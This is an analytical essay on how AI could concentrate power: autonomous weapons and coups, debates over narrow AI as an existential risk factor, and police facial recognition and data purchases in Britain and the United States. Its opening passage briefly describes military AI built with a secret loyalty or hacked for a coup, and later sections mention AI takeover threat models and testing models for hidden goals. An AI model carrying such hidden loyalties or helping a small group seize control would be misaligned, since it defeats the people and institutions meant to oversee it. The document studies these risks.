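Autonomous weapons might concentrate power because armed force could stop depending on soldiers, who can disobey. 80,000 Hours describes three ways one person might gain control of enough military AI to stage a coup: developers might build the systems to obey a head of state rather than the law, somebody might give them a secret loyalty, or a hostile group might hack them. A drone that recognises fuel tanks will attack for whoever loads its software and launches it, but these scenarios need far more capable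 systems.

Even so, a small number of such weapons could weaken one check on power, which is soldiers' refusal to fire on a crowd. Suppose one soldier in ten would refuse. A commander who sends 200 soldiers should expect about 20 refusals, and others may follow once they see their comrades lower their rifles. If five drone operators can do the same job, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none will refuse. As in the watcher example, the commander can also choose a small group more carefully and keep its members apart.

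Distance might also make refusal rarer. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that drones had already separated soldiers physically from the people they kill, and that autonomous weapons would also detach them from the decision to kill. A person who launches an autonomous drone at an area never has to decide to kill anyone in particular. Evidence from Sudan suggests that distance and a clear picture are not enough to make operators refuse, though nobody knows how many did.

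Soldiers' judgement does not always protect people, and Heyns also set out the argument that machines might follow the laws of war better than people do and save lives on all sides. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor", software that would keep a military robot within those laws. It might prevent some crimes by frightened or vengeful soldiers, but it would be less useful against a ruler who controls the software, because he could have it removed.

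Central control over software could also let orders spread faster. Hindustan Times reports that an uncrewed American fighter, the YFQ-44A, has switched between two companies' autonomy programs mid-flight, and that the air force can load new tactics as updates. An update could change the behaviour of every aircraft at once, without the time it takes to retrain a squadron of pilots. Pilots also know what they are learning, but only the people who wrote and approved an update need know what it does.

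### The people that drones still need

Even an autonomous drone depends on many people. In Zaporizhzhia, people had to train the software, load the maps, and build and launch the aircraft. Both sides in Ukraine have used millions of drones, which requires factories, imported parts and a great deal of transport. Some of the people and companies involved can refuse. Anthropic, for example, would not let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons.

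Refusing to help build a weapon is different from refusing to fire on a crowd, because an engineer who trains software to recognise a propane tank does not know which tank the weapon will hit, or whether the country will be at war when it does. Nvidia says its computers are consumer products for students and developers, that it does not sell them in Russia, and that it cannot track them after sale. A ruler can also buy components before anyone suspects their purpose.

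A ruler can also recruit the people he needs from abroad. A UN fact-finding mission estimated that recruiters brought in 350 to 2,000 Colombian contractors to operate drone systems and train RSF fighters, according to allAfrica's *Sudan*. Rulers hired foreign soldiers long before drones existed, partly because foreigners have fewer ties to the population. Drones make this easier if a few hundred technicians can do damage that used to take a much larger force. Sudan's case supports both sides of the argument, since the RSF needed skilled people but could find them abroad.

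Cheap drones might also help weaker forces fight stronger ones. The computer inside the Molniya sells from $249, and the UN human rights office has warned that autonomous weapons that target people could reach armed groups and criminals unless governments ban them. Ukraine has used drones to make up for some of the disadvantages of having a smaller population and economy than Russia, but Russia has built them in large numbers too. A rebel group with a few hundred drones can hurt a government but is still far from being able to replace it.

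In Sudan, access to a foreign supplier seems to have mattered more than the low price of drones. *‘You cannot hide from a drone strike’* (Princewill, 2026) reports that Turkish drones helped the army push the RSF out of the capital, Khartoum, in 2025. The RSF has used Chinese-made aircraft that researchers link to suppliers in the United Arab Emirates. *How Sudan Became a Laboratory for Drone Warfare, Thanks to Abu Dhabi* (Zaidan, 2026) blames the Emirates for the course the war has taken, but the Emirati government denies arming the RSF. Drones made each side somewhat less dependent on its own ground troops but more dependent on another state, which could stop the deliveries.

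Rich states can also buy uncrewed jets. The US Air Force has ordered two types into production and wants more than 150 aircraft by 2030, at a target price of about $30 million each. That is about a third of the price of an F-35 fighter but far more than any rebel group could afford. The jets will fly alongside crewed ones, and in a test in the autumn of 2026, a pilot in another aircraft gave the orders. People do less of the work, but the pilot can still decline to give an order.

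### Using such weapons at home

The wars show that software can steer a drone into a target after an operator loses contact, and probably that it can select an object from a category. They also show that armies will use such weapons once jamming makes piloted drones unreliable. They don't show that anyone adopted the weapons because soldiers were refusing to fight. A Ukrainian pilot who wants to stop a Russian tank has little reason to disobey, so the war in Ukraine doesn't test whether machines would replace pilots who disobeyed.

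Sudan comes closer, because both sides have used drones to kill their own compatriots. But the RSF grew out of the Janjaweed militias, which are accused of mass killings in Darfur two decades ago, carried out with rifles and on horseback. It already had plenty of people willing to kill civilians, so it did not need drones to replace soldiers who might disobey. The drones gave it greater reach and may have helped it take El Fasher.

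Repression at home also involves tasks that these weapons cannot do. In Xinjiang, the police needed large numbers of officials to search phones, visit homes and take people to camps. A drone can kill someone but cannot arrest or question him, and a ruler usually wants most of the population alive and working. Protesters are also harder to recognize than tanks because they look like anyone else on the street. Face recognition might help identify known opponents if the camera gets a clear view.

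These difficulties protect people less if the ruler only wants to frighten them. He could clear a square by attacking a few people in it, and would not need to identify them correctly. He would still have to find somebody to launch the drones, and the attack might turn the rest of the army against him.

In one respect, drones would probably be more effective against civilians than they are in war, because armies can jam radio links and shoot drones down. In Zaporizhzhia, defences include about 240 miles of netting and plastic sheets set at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. Protesters have no such equipment, and a government that controls the phone network could also cut off their calls.

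## The argument over whether narrow AI can lead to catastrophe, 2018–2026

The police systems, feeds and weapons described so far did their damage in particular countries. Since about 2018, researchers who study threats to all of humanity have argued over whether such systems could also contribute to a disaster from which it could not recover. Most of these researchers had worried about future AI that would outthink people and pursue its own goals. Face-matching software cannot do that, so anyone who thinks it could lead to a global catastrophe has to explain how.

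### Risks without a culprit

In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators blamed its unreliable vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the project, and the engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad compared with its competitors.

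Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, used the Uber crash to criticise the usual division of AI risks into misuse, in which somebody uses AI to do harm, and accidents, in which AI behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories direct attention to the last person or machine before the harm, so Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding a third, structural risk, which comes from the way a technology and people's incentives shape each other. A danger is structural to the extent that it would remain even if one person behaved better; a more cautious engineer at Uber, for example, would have faced the same pressure.

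Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. Software that analyses images and sensor data might help a state find its rival's submarines and missiles. Fear of losing them would give the rival a reason to fire first in a crisis. AI would have made the resulting war more likely, even if the war itself did not involve AI. They said it remained to be seen how plausible this was.

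Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, considered narrow systems more directly in *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*. He thought addictive software could become a large public health problem but not a catastrophe, and he worried more that AI would make global totalitarianism or a war between great powers more likely. In the comments, he suggested to another researcher, Paul Christiano, that Facebook's feed weakly steers the future towards polarisation. Christiano replied that it does so about as much as a toaster steers the world towards more toast. Any division the feed causes is a side effect of choosing posts for some other purpose, and better software would not necessarily divide people more.

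Christiano thought A/B testing came much closer to steering the future. In A/B testing, a company shows different versions of a product to different users and keeps the one that scores best. If the company measured results across whole populations and over long periods, it would push society towards whatever it was measuring. Facebook used a short-term version of this process when it judged changes to its feed by their effect on an interaction score.

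### Existential risk factors

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would destroy that potential, as would a collapse with no recovery or a repressive world government that never ended. An existential risk factor makes such a catastrophe more likely, or leaves people less able to respond to one, without being one itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might lead them to use nuclear weapons or develop worse ones.

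Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen applied this idea to AI short of human-level ability. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a great power war this century is 10%, and that the chance of an existential catastrophe is 5% with such a war and 1% without it. The total risk is 1.4% (0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 1%). If an AI arms race raised the chance of war to 15%, the total would rise to 1.6%. In general:

added risk = rise in the chance of war × (risk with war − risk without war)

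Here that is 0.05 × 0.04, or 0.2 percentage points. This is small compared with the one-in-ten chance Ord gives to an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the coming century. But with about 8 billion people alive, a 0.2% chance of extinction amounts to 16 million expected deaths, which is why these researchers take small probabilities seriously.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen look at relationships between states, technology companies and citizens. Competition between states could start an arms race, powerful technology companies could lobby against laws that protect the public, and governments could use surveillance to build a repressive regime that its citizens cannot remove.

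Their diagram uses arrows to connect these relationships to six sources of existential risk. Tension between states affects five of them, whereas the relationship between a state and its citizens affects only one, the risk of a stable repressive regime. They therefore tentatively conclude that surveillance is of less concern. The number of arrows is a poor guide to how concerning surveillance is, as they partly acknowledge, because one arrow can represent a much larger risk than five others. Surveillance is also an unusually direct route to catastrophe, because a permanent, worldwide repressive regime would itself be a catastrophe, whereas an arms race would have to lead to a war or some other disaster.

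Their arguments that feeds could lead to catastrophe have more steps. One involves a pandemic and starts from the claim that ranking posts for engagement promotes misleading ones. The 2020 experiments cast some doubt on this, since Facebook's ranked feed contained less untrustworthy material than a chronological one.

Next, people who read these posts have to lose trust in the authorities. In another of the 2020 studies, seeing much less misinformation did not measurably change people's attitudes, though trust in vaccines may respond differently. Enough readers then have to refuse to isolate, wear masks or get vaccinated. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point to the anti-vaccination conspiracy theories that spread on social media during the COVID-19 pandemic. Their example shows that people saw such claims, but not how many refused a vaccine because of them.

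Finally, this has to make the disease so much more damaging that humanity never recovers. COVID-19 killed millions of people without coming close to that. A far deadlier disease would also give people a much stronger reason to follow medical advice.

If the four steps were independent and each had a 50% chance of being true, the whole chain would have about a 6% chance (0.5⁴). At 80% each, it would have about a 41% chance. If all four were true, the feed might still add very little to the death toll. Even if this chain is weak, feeds could contribute to catastrophe in other ways, for example by making it harder to agree on climate policy.

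### Control that never ends

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), argues that surveillance, persuasion and autonomous weapons could together let a small group lock in its control over society, perhaps permanently, without enlisting millions of citizens as officials. This might happen without the group planning it. A government afraid that terrorists would use AI to make new diseases could start monitoring everyone and restrict powerful AI to a trusted minority, who might then refuse to give it up.

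Combining the three uses makes the argument stronger, because each could make up for a weakness in the others. Cameras can identify the organisers of a protest but cannot disperse it. Drones can do that, though a ruler would still need cameras to find out who is planning the next one. However, the campaign in Xinjiang needed hundreds of thousands of officials even with extensive surveillance.

Hendrycks and colleagues also note that dictatorships often fall at moments of weakness, such as the dictator's death, and argue that AI could keep a regime going because it would be hard to "kill". To do this, the AI would have to be able to govern, or at least be obeyed by officials. Face-recognition software can help police watch a dead dictator's rivals, but it cannot choose his successor.

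Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control without anyone planning it. They argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and fight. Even autocracies have to educate their workers, which Kulveit and colleagues say helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after two generations. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. If AI did most of the work, other governments could live on taxes from AI companies in much the same way.

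They also argue that AI could free a government from its dependence on police officers and soldiers, whose support it may lose if it badly mistreats the communities they come from. Narrow systems could begin to reduce this dependence, but not the government's dependence on taxes, because surveillance software does not replace a country's taxpayers.

Oil states also suggest that a ruler who doesn't depend on taxpayers can still lose power. Muammar Gaddafi had plenty of oil money but was overthrown in Libya in 2011, after an uprising and foreign air strikes. Norway has even more oil wealth per person and remains a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. The effect of AI revenue might likewise depend on how well citizens could hold their government to account before the revenue arrived.

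### Many smaller failures

Ord describes an existential catastrophe as "the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts this decisive kind of risk, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine, with an accumulative kind, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until it collapses under a shock it might once have survived.

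She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, people censor themselves because of surveillance, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments struggle to restore order because people no longer trust what they read, and each government is too busy at home to help the others. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

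In this account, feeds and surveillance are dangerous even if nobody uses them to take power, because they erode the trust people would need in an emergency. One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that quickly disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but it is weak evidence for an irreversible collapse, because the same connections helped scientists share data and companies distribute vaccines, and most economies recovered within a few years.

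Another objection is that no one could predict how so many disruptions would interact. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity realistic and suggests that regulators watch for warning signs, as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. To distinguish a society close to collapse from one in temporary difficulty, regulators would need to know roughly how much disruption a society can take, a question she leaves to later work.

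### How much AI the arguments need

Several of these arguments depend on systems more capable than those that police forces, armies and social media companies have used so far. The table includes the coups that Forethought describes.

| Argument | Route to catastrophe | AI required |
|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Fear of losing its missiles leads a state to strike first | Narrow AI good enough to find hidden weapons |
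| Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen | AI worsens war, pandemics, climate change or repression | Existing AI and its near successors |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A small group makes its control permanent | Narrow AI to begin with, then systems that can replace officials |
| Kasirzadeh | Many disruptions leave society unable to survive a shock | Capable AI agents throughout the economy |
| Kulveit and colleagues | States and companies stop needing people | AI that can do most human work |
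| Forethought | Leaders take power without human supporters | AI that can replace soldiers and officials |

In the arguments that require the least capable AI, AI also plays the smallest role in the catastrophe. In the nuclear example and in most of Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's causal chains, AI worsens some other danger, which then kills people.

### Whether a regime could last for ever

A dictatorship can last a long time without AI, though AI might make it last longer. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, and the Communist Party ruled the Soviet Union for about seventy years.

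Beraja and colleagues estimated that police face-recognition software in China reduced weather-driven unrest by about a quarter. If a regime had a 3% chance of falling each year and AI cut this by a quarter too (a generous guess), to 2.25%, its chance of lasting a century would roughly double, from about 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰) to 10% (0.9775¹⁰⁰), but its chance of lasting a thousand years would still be less than one in a billion.

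To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, the regime would need to reduce its annual risk to about 0.07%, which is less than a fortieth of where it started. The calculation treats the risk as constant, whereas AI might keep improving or a regime might become more secure with age. But it suggests that evidence of a moderate effect on unrest, even if it is sound, supports the claim that AI prolongs dictatorships much better than the claim that it makes them permanent. (An extra decade of dictatorship is of course terrible for the people who live through it.)

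Regimes that watch their citizens closely also fall. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff and many more informants in a country of roughly 16 million, yet the government collapsed in 1989. Surveillance did not help it much once so many people were unhappy. Its leaders could no longer count on Soviet troops, and their own security forces did not shoot the crowds in Leipzig.

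Someone who fears permanent dictatorship can reply that East Germany's rulers still depended on people who might refuse to shoot, and that autonomous weapons could remove that dependence. The reply is reasonable, but it relies on weapons that can control a population for years, whereas the autonomous weapons used in war so far have mostly destroyed particular targets.

### From one country to the world

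Even a permanent dictatorship confined to one country would leave most of humanity free. The catastrophe that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe would require worldwide repression, either because one state conquered or dominated the others or because every country became repressive independently.

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found AI surveillance in every major region of the world, in both advanced democracies and closed autocracies. His research shows that many governments want the technology, but not that it makes them alike, since a democracy and a dictatorship can buy the same cameras and put very different limits on the police.

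If rivals adopt the same tools, no state should be able to keep a lead for long. Russia and Ukraine, for example, have both used millions of drones, and neither has been able to dominate the other. Such a balance would make a single world dictatorship less likely, but it would not protect citizens whose own governments used the tools on them.

Competition can also spread weapons that neither side wanted. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought his country would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and were "operating at machine speed". If officials in rival countries reason this way, each may treat the other's preparations as a reason to go ahead. But competition also gives exiles somewhere to flee and foreign governments a motive to help a dictator's opponents.

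A world dictatorship could therefore arise only if something ended the competition between states. A military lead large enough to neutralise other countries' deterrents, which Stead and Hobbs worry about, would do so, and narrow AI might contribute to one if it could find every nuclear submarine. Better cameras or a more engaging feed would not be enough. Narrow AI seems more likely to make many countries somewhat more repressive than to put all of them under one ruler.

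### Contributing to a catastrophe and causing one

Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare AI to the railways before the First World War. Armies had to follow interlocking timetables, so their leaders had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. According to one prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis into a general war, even though the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still disagree about how much the railways mattered, and it would be even harder to estimate how much AI might contribute to a future war.

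The idea of a risk factor can also become too broad to be useful. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen count the carbon emissions from training AI as one, citing an estimate of 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide for one language model, or about 125 return flights between New York and Beijing. That is less than a hundred-millionth of the world's annual emissions. The technology industry emits far more, an estimated 3% to 3.6% of all greenhouse gases in 2020. But by this standard steelmaking and air travel are also existential risk factors, and a government could not give all of them priority.

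The term "structural risk" has a similar problem. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that the category will have vague boundaries if it covers every risk in which structural causes are especially important. The Uber crash was both an accident and a result of commercial pressure, so a regulator could not work out what to do about it from the label alone.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's best reply is that looking at incentives can reveal remedies people would otherwise miss. Punishing one Uber engineer would leave the next one under the same pressure, whereas a safety rule that applied to every company would remove the advantage of switching off automatic braking. No authority can impose such a rule on rival states, but states have sometimes agreed to limit themselves, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The category of structural risk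 is therefore most useful for dangers that no company or country can reduce alone, and less useful where a government could stop what its own police are doing.

### Present harms and future AI

Researchers who study bias, surveillance and other present harms have often worked separately from those who study existential risk, and the two groups have sometimes been hostile to each other. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google to speak about the dangers of AI, told CNN that his concerns differed from those of Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of present-day AI. He did not consider hers "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh thinks this separation is a mistake, because present harms could build up into an existential one.

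In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini asks people concerned about present harms to see that fears of "AI Doom" mostly take their own worries one step further. He wants them and the people who fear doom to convince everyone else that AI could go wrong before arguing about how badly. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* adds that many people stop listening when catastrophic risk is described as something only a distant, human-like AI could cause. Its examples are biological weapons and cyberattacks, where narrow AI could do great damage without the long causal chains that the argument about feeds requires.

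Cooperation is easiest where one measure serves both purposes. A law that stops the police from searching every street camera without a warrant protects people now and denies a future ruler a tool he would otherwise inherit. But money and legislators' time are limited, and many measures serve only one purpose. For example, testing a future general-purpose model for hidden goals would not help a Uyghur whose relative is in a camp.

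Presenting every harm as a possible cause of extinction could also backfire. Detaining perhaps a million people in Xinjiang is wrong whether or not it makes a global dictatorship likelier, and campaigners who base their case on that link let opponents argue about the link instead of the camps. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen avoid this by treating existential risk as additional to the harm AI already does.

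Preventing the misuse of AI sometimes conflicts with preventing the concentration of power. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep AI that could help terrorists build biological weapons out of most people's hands, but they recognise that this could leave too much power with the few who have it. They recommend putting the most dangerous systems under democratic control and using no more surveillance than necessary. Someone would still have to decide how much surveillance is necessary, and the officials who run it have an obvious interest in that decision.

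## AI surveillance in democracies and the laws that limit it, 2019–2026

Democracies also have to decide how much surveillance is necessary, but police have often started using the technology before the country has decided. By July 2026, about 18 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales used live face recognition in some form, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*, although Parliament had passed no law specifically governing it. In the United States, immigration agents identify people on the street with a phone app. Both countries have independent courts and competitive elections, which Xinjiang lacks, so their experience gives some idea of how well such checks work once the police have the software.

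### Three million faces in London

The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, usually parks a van with cameras in a busy street and puts up warning signs. According to The Straits Times' *On London’s streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*, software compares every passer-by's face with a watchlist of about 17,000 people and deletes the face data if there is no match. If there is a match, the software alerts an officer in the van, and colleagues on the pavement decide whether to stop the person.

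The cameras led to 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Over a quarter of the arrests were of people involved in violence against women and girls. The software scanned more than 3 million faces in that time and raised 10 false alerts. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that officers arrested none of these ten people and did not stop four of them.

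Ten errors in 3 million is one in 300,000, a much lower rate than in the earlier example, where a street camera wrongly flagged one person in a thousand. If the list had 17,000 names throughout, the software made about one false match in every 5 billion comparisons. Most of the photographs on the list help accuracy because they come from police custody, where people face the camera in good light. The force leaves out CCTV stills because they are not accurate enough. These figures don't measure how many wanted people walked past without an alert.

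Eight of the ten people were black. Even if 40% of those who passed the cameras had been black, well above the share in London's population, chance alone would produce eight or more only about one time in 80. The software may be worse at telling black people apart. Another possible cause is that the watchlist contains a disproportionate number of black people, which would give black passers-by more lookalikes on it. The force says a National Physical Laboratory test found no statistically significant bias, but others dispute that interpretation.

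The Metropolitan Police defend their facial recognition cameras mainly by citing the people they have caught. By November 2026 the force had linked more than 3,000 arrests since 2024 to the cameras, and over 2,000 of those people had appeared in court, according to UKNIP's *Met Police launch handheld facial recognition trial in London*. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the force's use of the technology, told The Straits Times that the cameras had identified a convicted paedophile walking hand in hand with an eight-year-old girl. He went back to prison. A passing officer probably would not have recognised him.

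The cameras' effect on crime is less clear. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* describes a six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, that ended in March 2026. The police scanned 470,000 faces, made 173 arrests and had one false alert. Crime in the area was 10.5% lower than a year earlier, but this figure is not measured against a similar district without cameras. The government reports that knife crime has fallen by 11% across the country since the last general election.

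The British Transport Police used facial recognition to scan over half a million people in London and arrested nobody (Carter, 2026, *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial*). Results probably depend heavily on who is on the watchlist and where the police put the cameras. The government keeps no central record of the arrests or convictions that follow these scans.

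Based on the rate of one arrest every 35 minutes, the cameras in the Croydon trial ran for about 100 hours and checked some 4,700 faces an hour against the list. No team of officers could check that many faces from memory, though the police still need officers nearby to make the arrests.

### Who goes on the list

Each police force compiles its own watchlist before a deployment and typically discards it afterwards, according to LBC's *Top Met cop says national facial recognition 'watchlist' would be vital*. Forces also authorise their own deployments, so no judge reviews them beforehand.

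People can challenge police use of live facial recognition in court after it has happened. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police, partly because its officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the technology. Shaun Thompson, a community worker, later challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy with Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The cameras had misidentified Thompson as his brother, who was on a watchlist. CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police’s live facial recognition policy* reports that officers threatened to arrest him when he declined to give his fingerprints.

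In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the High Court upheld the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy. But Page (2026) points out in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the challenge was narrow. The judges had to decide whether the policy was clear enough for people to foresee how the police would use the cameras, not whether scanning 3 million people was a proportionate way to make 962 arrests.

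The British police and government have kept expanding the use of live face recognition. Officers first used it at a protest in May 2026, during an anti-immigration march in central London. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, plans to increase the number of live face recognition vans from 10 to 50, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans*, and to use the technology for general immigration enforcement. It has also considered letting the police search passport and driving-licence photographs. This would probably matter most for the concentration of power, because passport photographs cover most adults, not just the arrested people in custody photographs, and could be used to identify almost everyone at a march.

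Retrospective searches, in which police compare a face from a recording with stored photographs, attract less protest but may be less well controlled. The data-protection regulator made 29 recommendations after auditing the Metropolitan Police, and all three urgent ones concerned retrospective searches, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*. The auditors rated the force's overall controls "reasonable" but could not confirm that investigators followed the rules on how long to keep the photographs they searched with.

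In November 2026 the Home Office promised a law requiring police use of facial recognition to be proportionate and based on intelligence. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that a new regulator could pause a force's deployments. Big Brother Watch objected that the government was relying on codes of practice, with little legal accountability for police who breach them. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* reports that Big Brother Watch and eleven other groups want a judge or another independent authority to approve each deployment, and that they oppose using the cameras at protests. William Webster, the biometrics commissioner, welcomed the plan but asked whether the regulator would have enough money and expertise.

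Scotland's government says it will make sure that any police use of facial-recognition cameras is lawful before it begins. Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* notes that the police are at least two years from a workable business case for the cameras. Limits are easier to set now than they would be once people depended on the system.

### Mobile Fortify

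Agents of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use an app called Mobile Fortify. They point a phone at someone's face, and the app searches government databases for a name and sometimes an immigration status. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) adapted it from technology used at ports of entry, at first for agents near the southern border. Officials said agents had used it more than 100,000 times, according to The Independent's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology*. They also said it speeds up arrests and helps agents detain fewer people who are in the country legally. The last claim could well be true for people who aren't carrying their papers, provided the app identifies them correctly.

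The app's database holds about 200 million photographs, according to tportal's *Aplikacija izazvala pobunu*. That is nearly 12,000 times as many as a London watchlist. If the app made false matches as rarely as London's cameras, once in 5 billion comparisons, and searched every photograph each time, it would make 0.04 false matches per scan, or about 4,000 in 100,000 scans. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs both agencies, says the app has a high matching threshold and searches only limited immigration databases, so the true number may be lower. Bad light and hurried photographs would raise the number. In one raid, the app gave two different wrong names for the same detained woman.

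Such mistakes are hard to correct on the spot. According to department documents cited by tportal, people cannot refuse a scan, even if they are citizens. Tportal also reports that agents have sometimes disregarded papers that contradicted the app.

In early 2026 the department sent thousands of agents to Minnesota, where they used the app. The city of Minneapolis estimated that the operation led to about 4,000 arrests, but the estimate does not show how many of them depended on the app. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, argue that the app turned immigration enforcement into a dragnet that also reaches citizens.

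Illinois and Chicago sued the federal government in January 2026. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet* describes their argument that Congress authorised biometric surveillance technology for tracking foreigners entering and leaving the country, not for street stops. At ports of entry, CBP had limited how long it kept photographs and let citizens opt out. Illinois and Chicago claim that the agencies dropped these limits when they began using the technology inland.

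Democrats in Congress proposed a bill to confine mobile facial recognition apps to ports of entry and destroy the data collected from citizens, but Republicans were likely to block it, according to Biometric Update's *Lawmakers move to rein in ICE’s use of mobile facial recognition*. Cox (2026) reported in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that ICE planned to give a face-scanning app to potentially more than a thousand other agencies.

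### Buying what would otherwise need a warrant

Many phone apps record where their users are, and some of this information passes through advertising companies to data brokers, who sell it. The records usually contain a code instead of a name, but a phone that is at one address every night and another every weekday is fairly easy to connect to its owner.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week of someone's location history from a phone company. To get a warrant, an officer has to persuade a judge that there is good reason to expect evidence of a crime. Some agencies buy similar records from data brokers without a warrant. They argue that the ruling does not apply because the broker sells willingly and users agreed to share their location with an app. A 1986 law also restricts what phone and internet companies may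 give the government, but it does not cover most brokers.

A data purchase can also cover far more people than a warrant. An officer usually asks a judge for the records of a particular suspect, whereas a broker can sell location data for every phone that was near a mosque or a demonstration on a given day. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that ICE, CBP and the Secret Service had bought phone location data without following the department's privacy rules.

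The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have required agencies to get a court order before obtaining such data from brokers. The House of Representatives passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. Opponents say it makes little sense to deny American police information that any company or foreign government can buy. However, police, unlike advertisers, can use the data to send officers to someone's home.

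The three methods differ most in whether anybody outside the agency can find out about a search and object.

| | London's live cameras | Mobile Fortify | Bought location data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can search | Police at a deployment with warning signs | Agents with the app | Officials with access to the purchased data |
| Who approves | The police force | The agent, on the spot | The agency that signs the contract |
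| What the agency keeps | Records of alerts and arrests, but not the faces of other passers-by | Photographs, for a long time according to the Illinois lawsuit | Whatever the contract and the agency's own rules allow |
| Who can challenge it | People who are stopped, campaigners and the data regulator | States and people who are scanned, but only afterwards | Very few people, because those in the data seldom know |

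### Linking records with language models

Police in Xinjiang mostly linked records by identity-card number, but a language model can link records that lack one. If a report mentions a nurse who drives a blue van and lives above a bakery, the model can search employment, vehicle and address records for those details.

An official who spent five minutes on each of an agency's million written reports would need about 83,000 hours, or more than 40 years of full-time work, to read them all. A language model could do it in days. If the model linked 1% of the reports to the wrong person, it would make 10,000 errors, and an official who saw only a fluent summary would have little reason to suspect one.

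ICE already uses language models for a simpler version of this. The Department of Homeland Security's public inventory of its AI systems includes a tool from Palantir, an American data company, that summarises and translates tips from the public. Palantir also runs ICE's system for managing investigations. *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) describes court records from Maine that show how CBP can use ICE's data on a person in its screening. If agents record someone watching an arrest, that person might therefore face extra questions at an airport. Kimery also reports that Palantir is expanding its case management, biometrics and analytics in a new "lakehouse", a single store for tables and raw files such as documents and images.

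If a language model replaces the clerks who compile such files, its supplier might still refuse, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon wanted to use its models without a ban on mass domestic surveillance.

### Authoritarianism by design

Sania and colleagues compared six systems and found smaller differences between democracies and autocracies than they had expected. They concluded that authoritarian outcomes come from choices about how to design and use a system, and that a country's type of government does not determine those choices.

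Flock Safety, a private American company, has number-plate cameras in over 6,000 cities. Businesses and homeowners' associations own the data from their cameras and can share it with the police. Informal sharing has also let federal agencies get around state laws on such data. Officers have to enter a reason for each search, but many enter something so vague that an auditor could not tell whether the search was proper. No single body has enough control of the network to shut it down.

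The Metropolitan Police's handheld face-matching app does almost the same job as Mobile Fortify, which ICE agents use. In November 2026 the force gave its app to 100 officers for six months. They may search only custody photographs, and only after detaining someone or when they suspect an offence and cannot establish who the person is. ICE agents scan people they encounter against a far larger collection. The rules and databases differ much more than the face-matching does, which supports the claim that whether a country is a democracy is a poor predictor of how its government will use a system.

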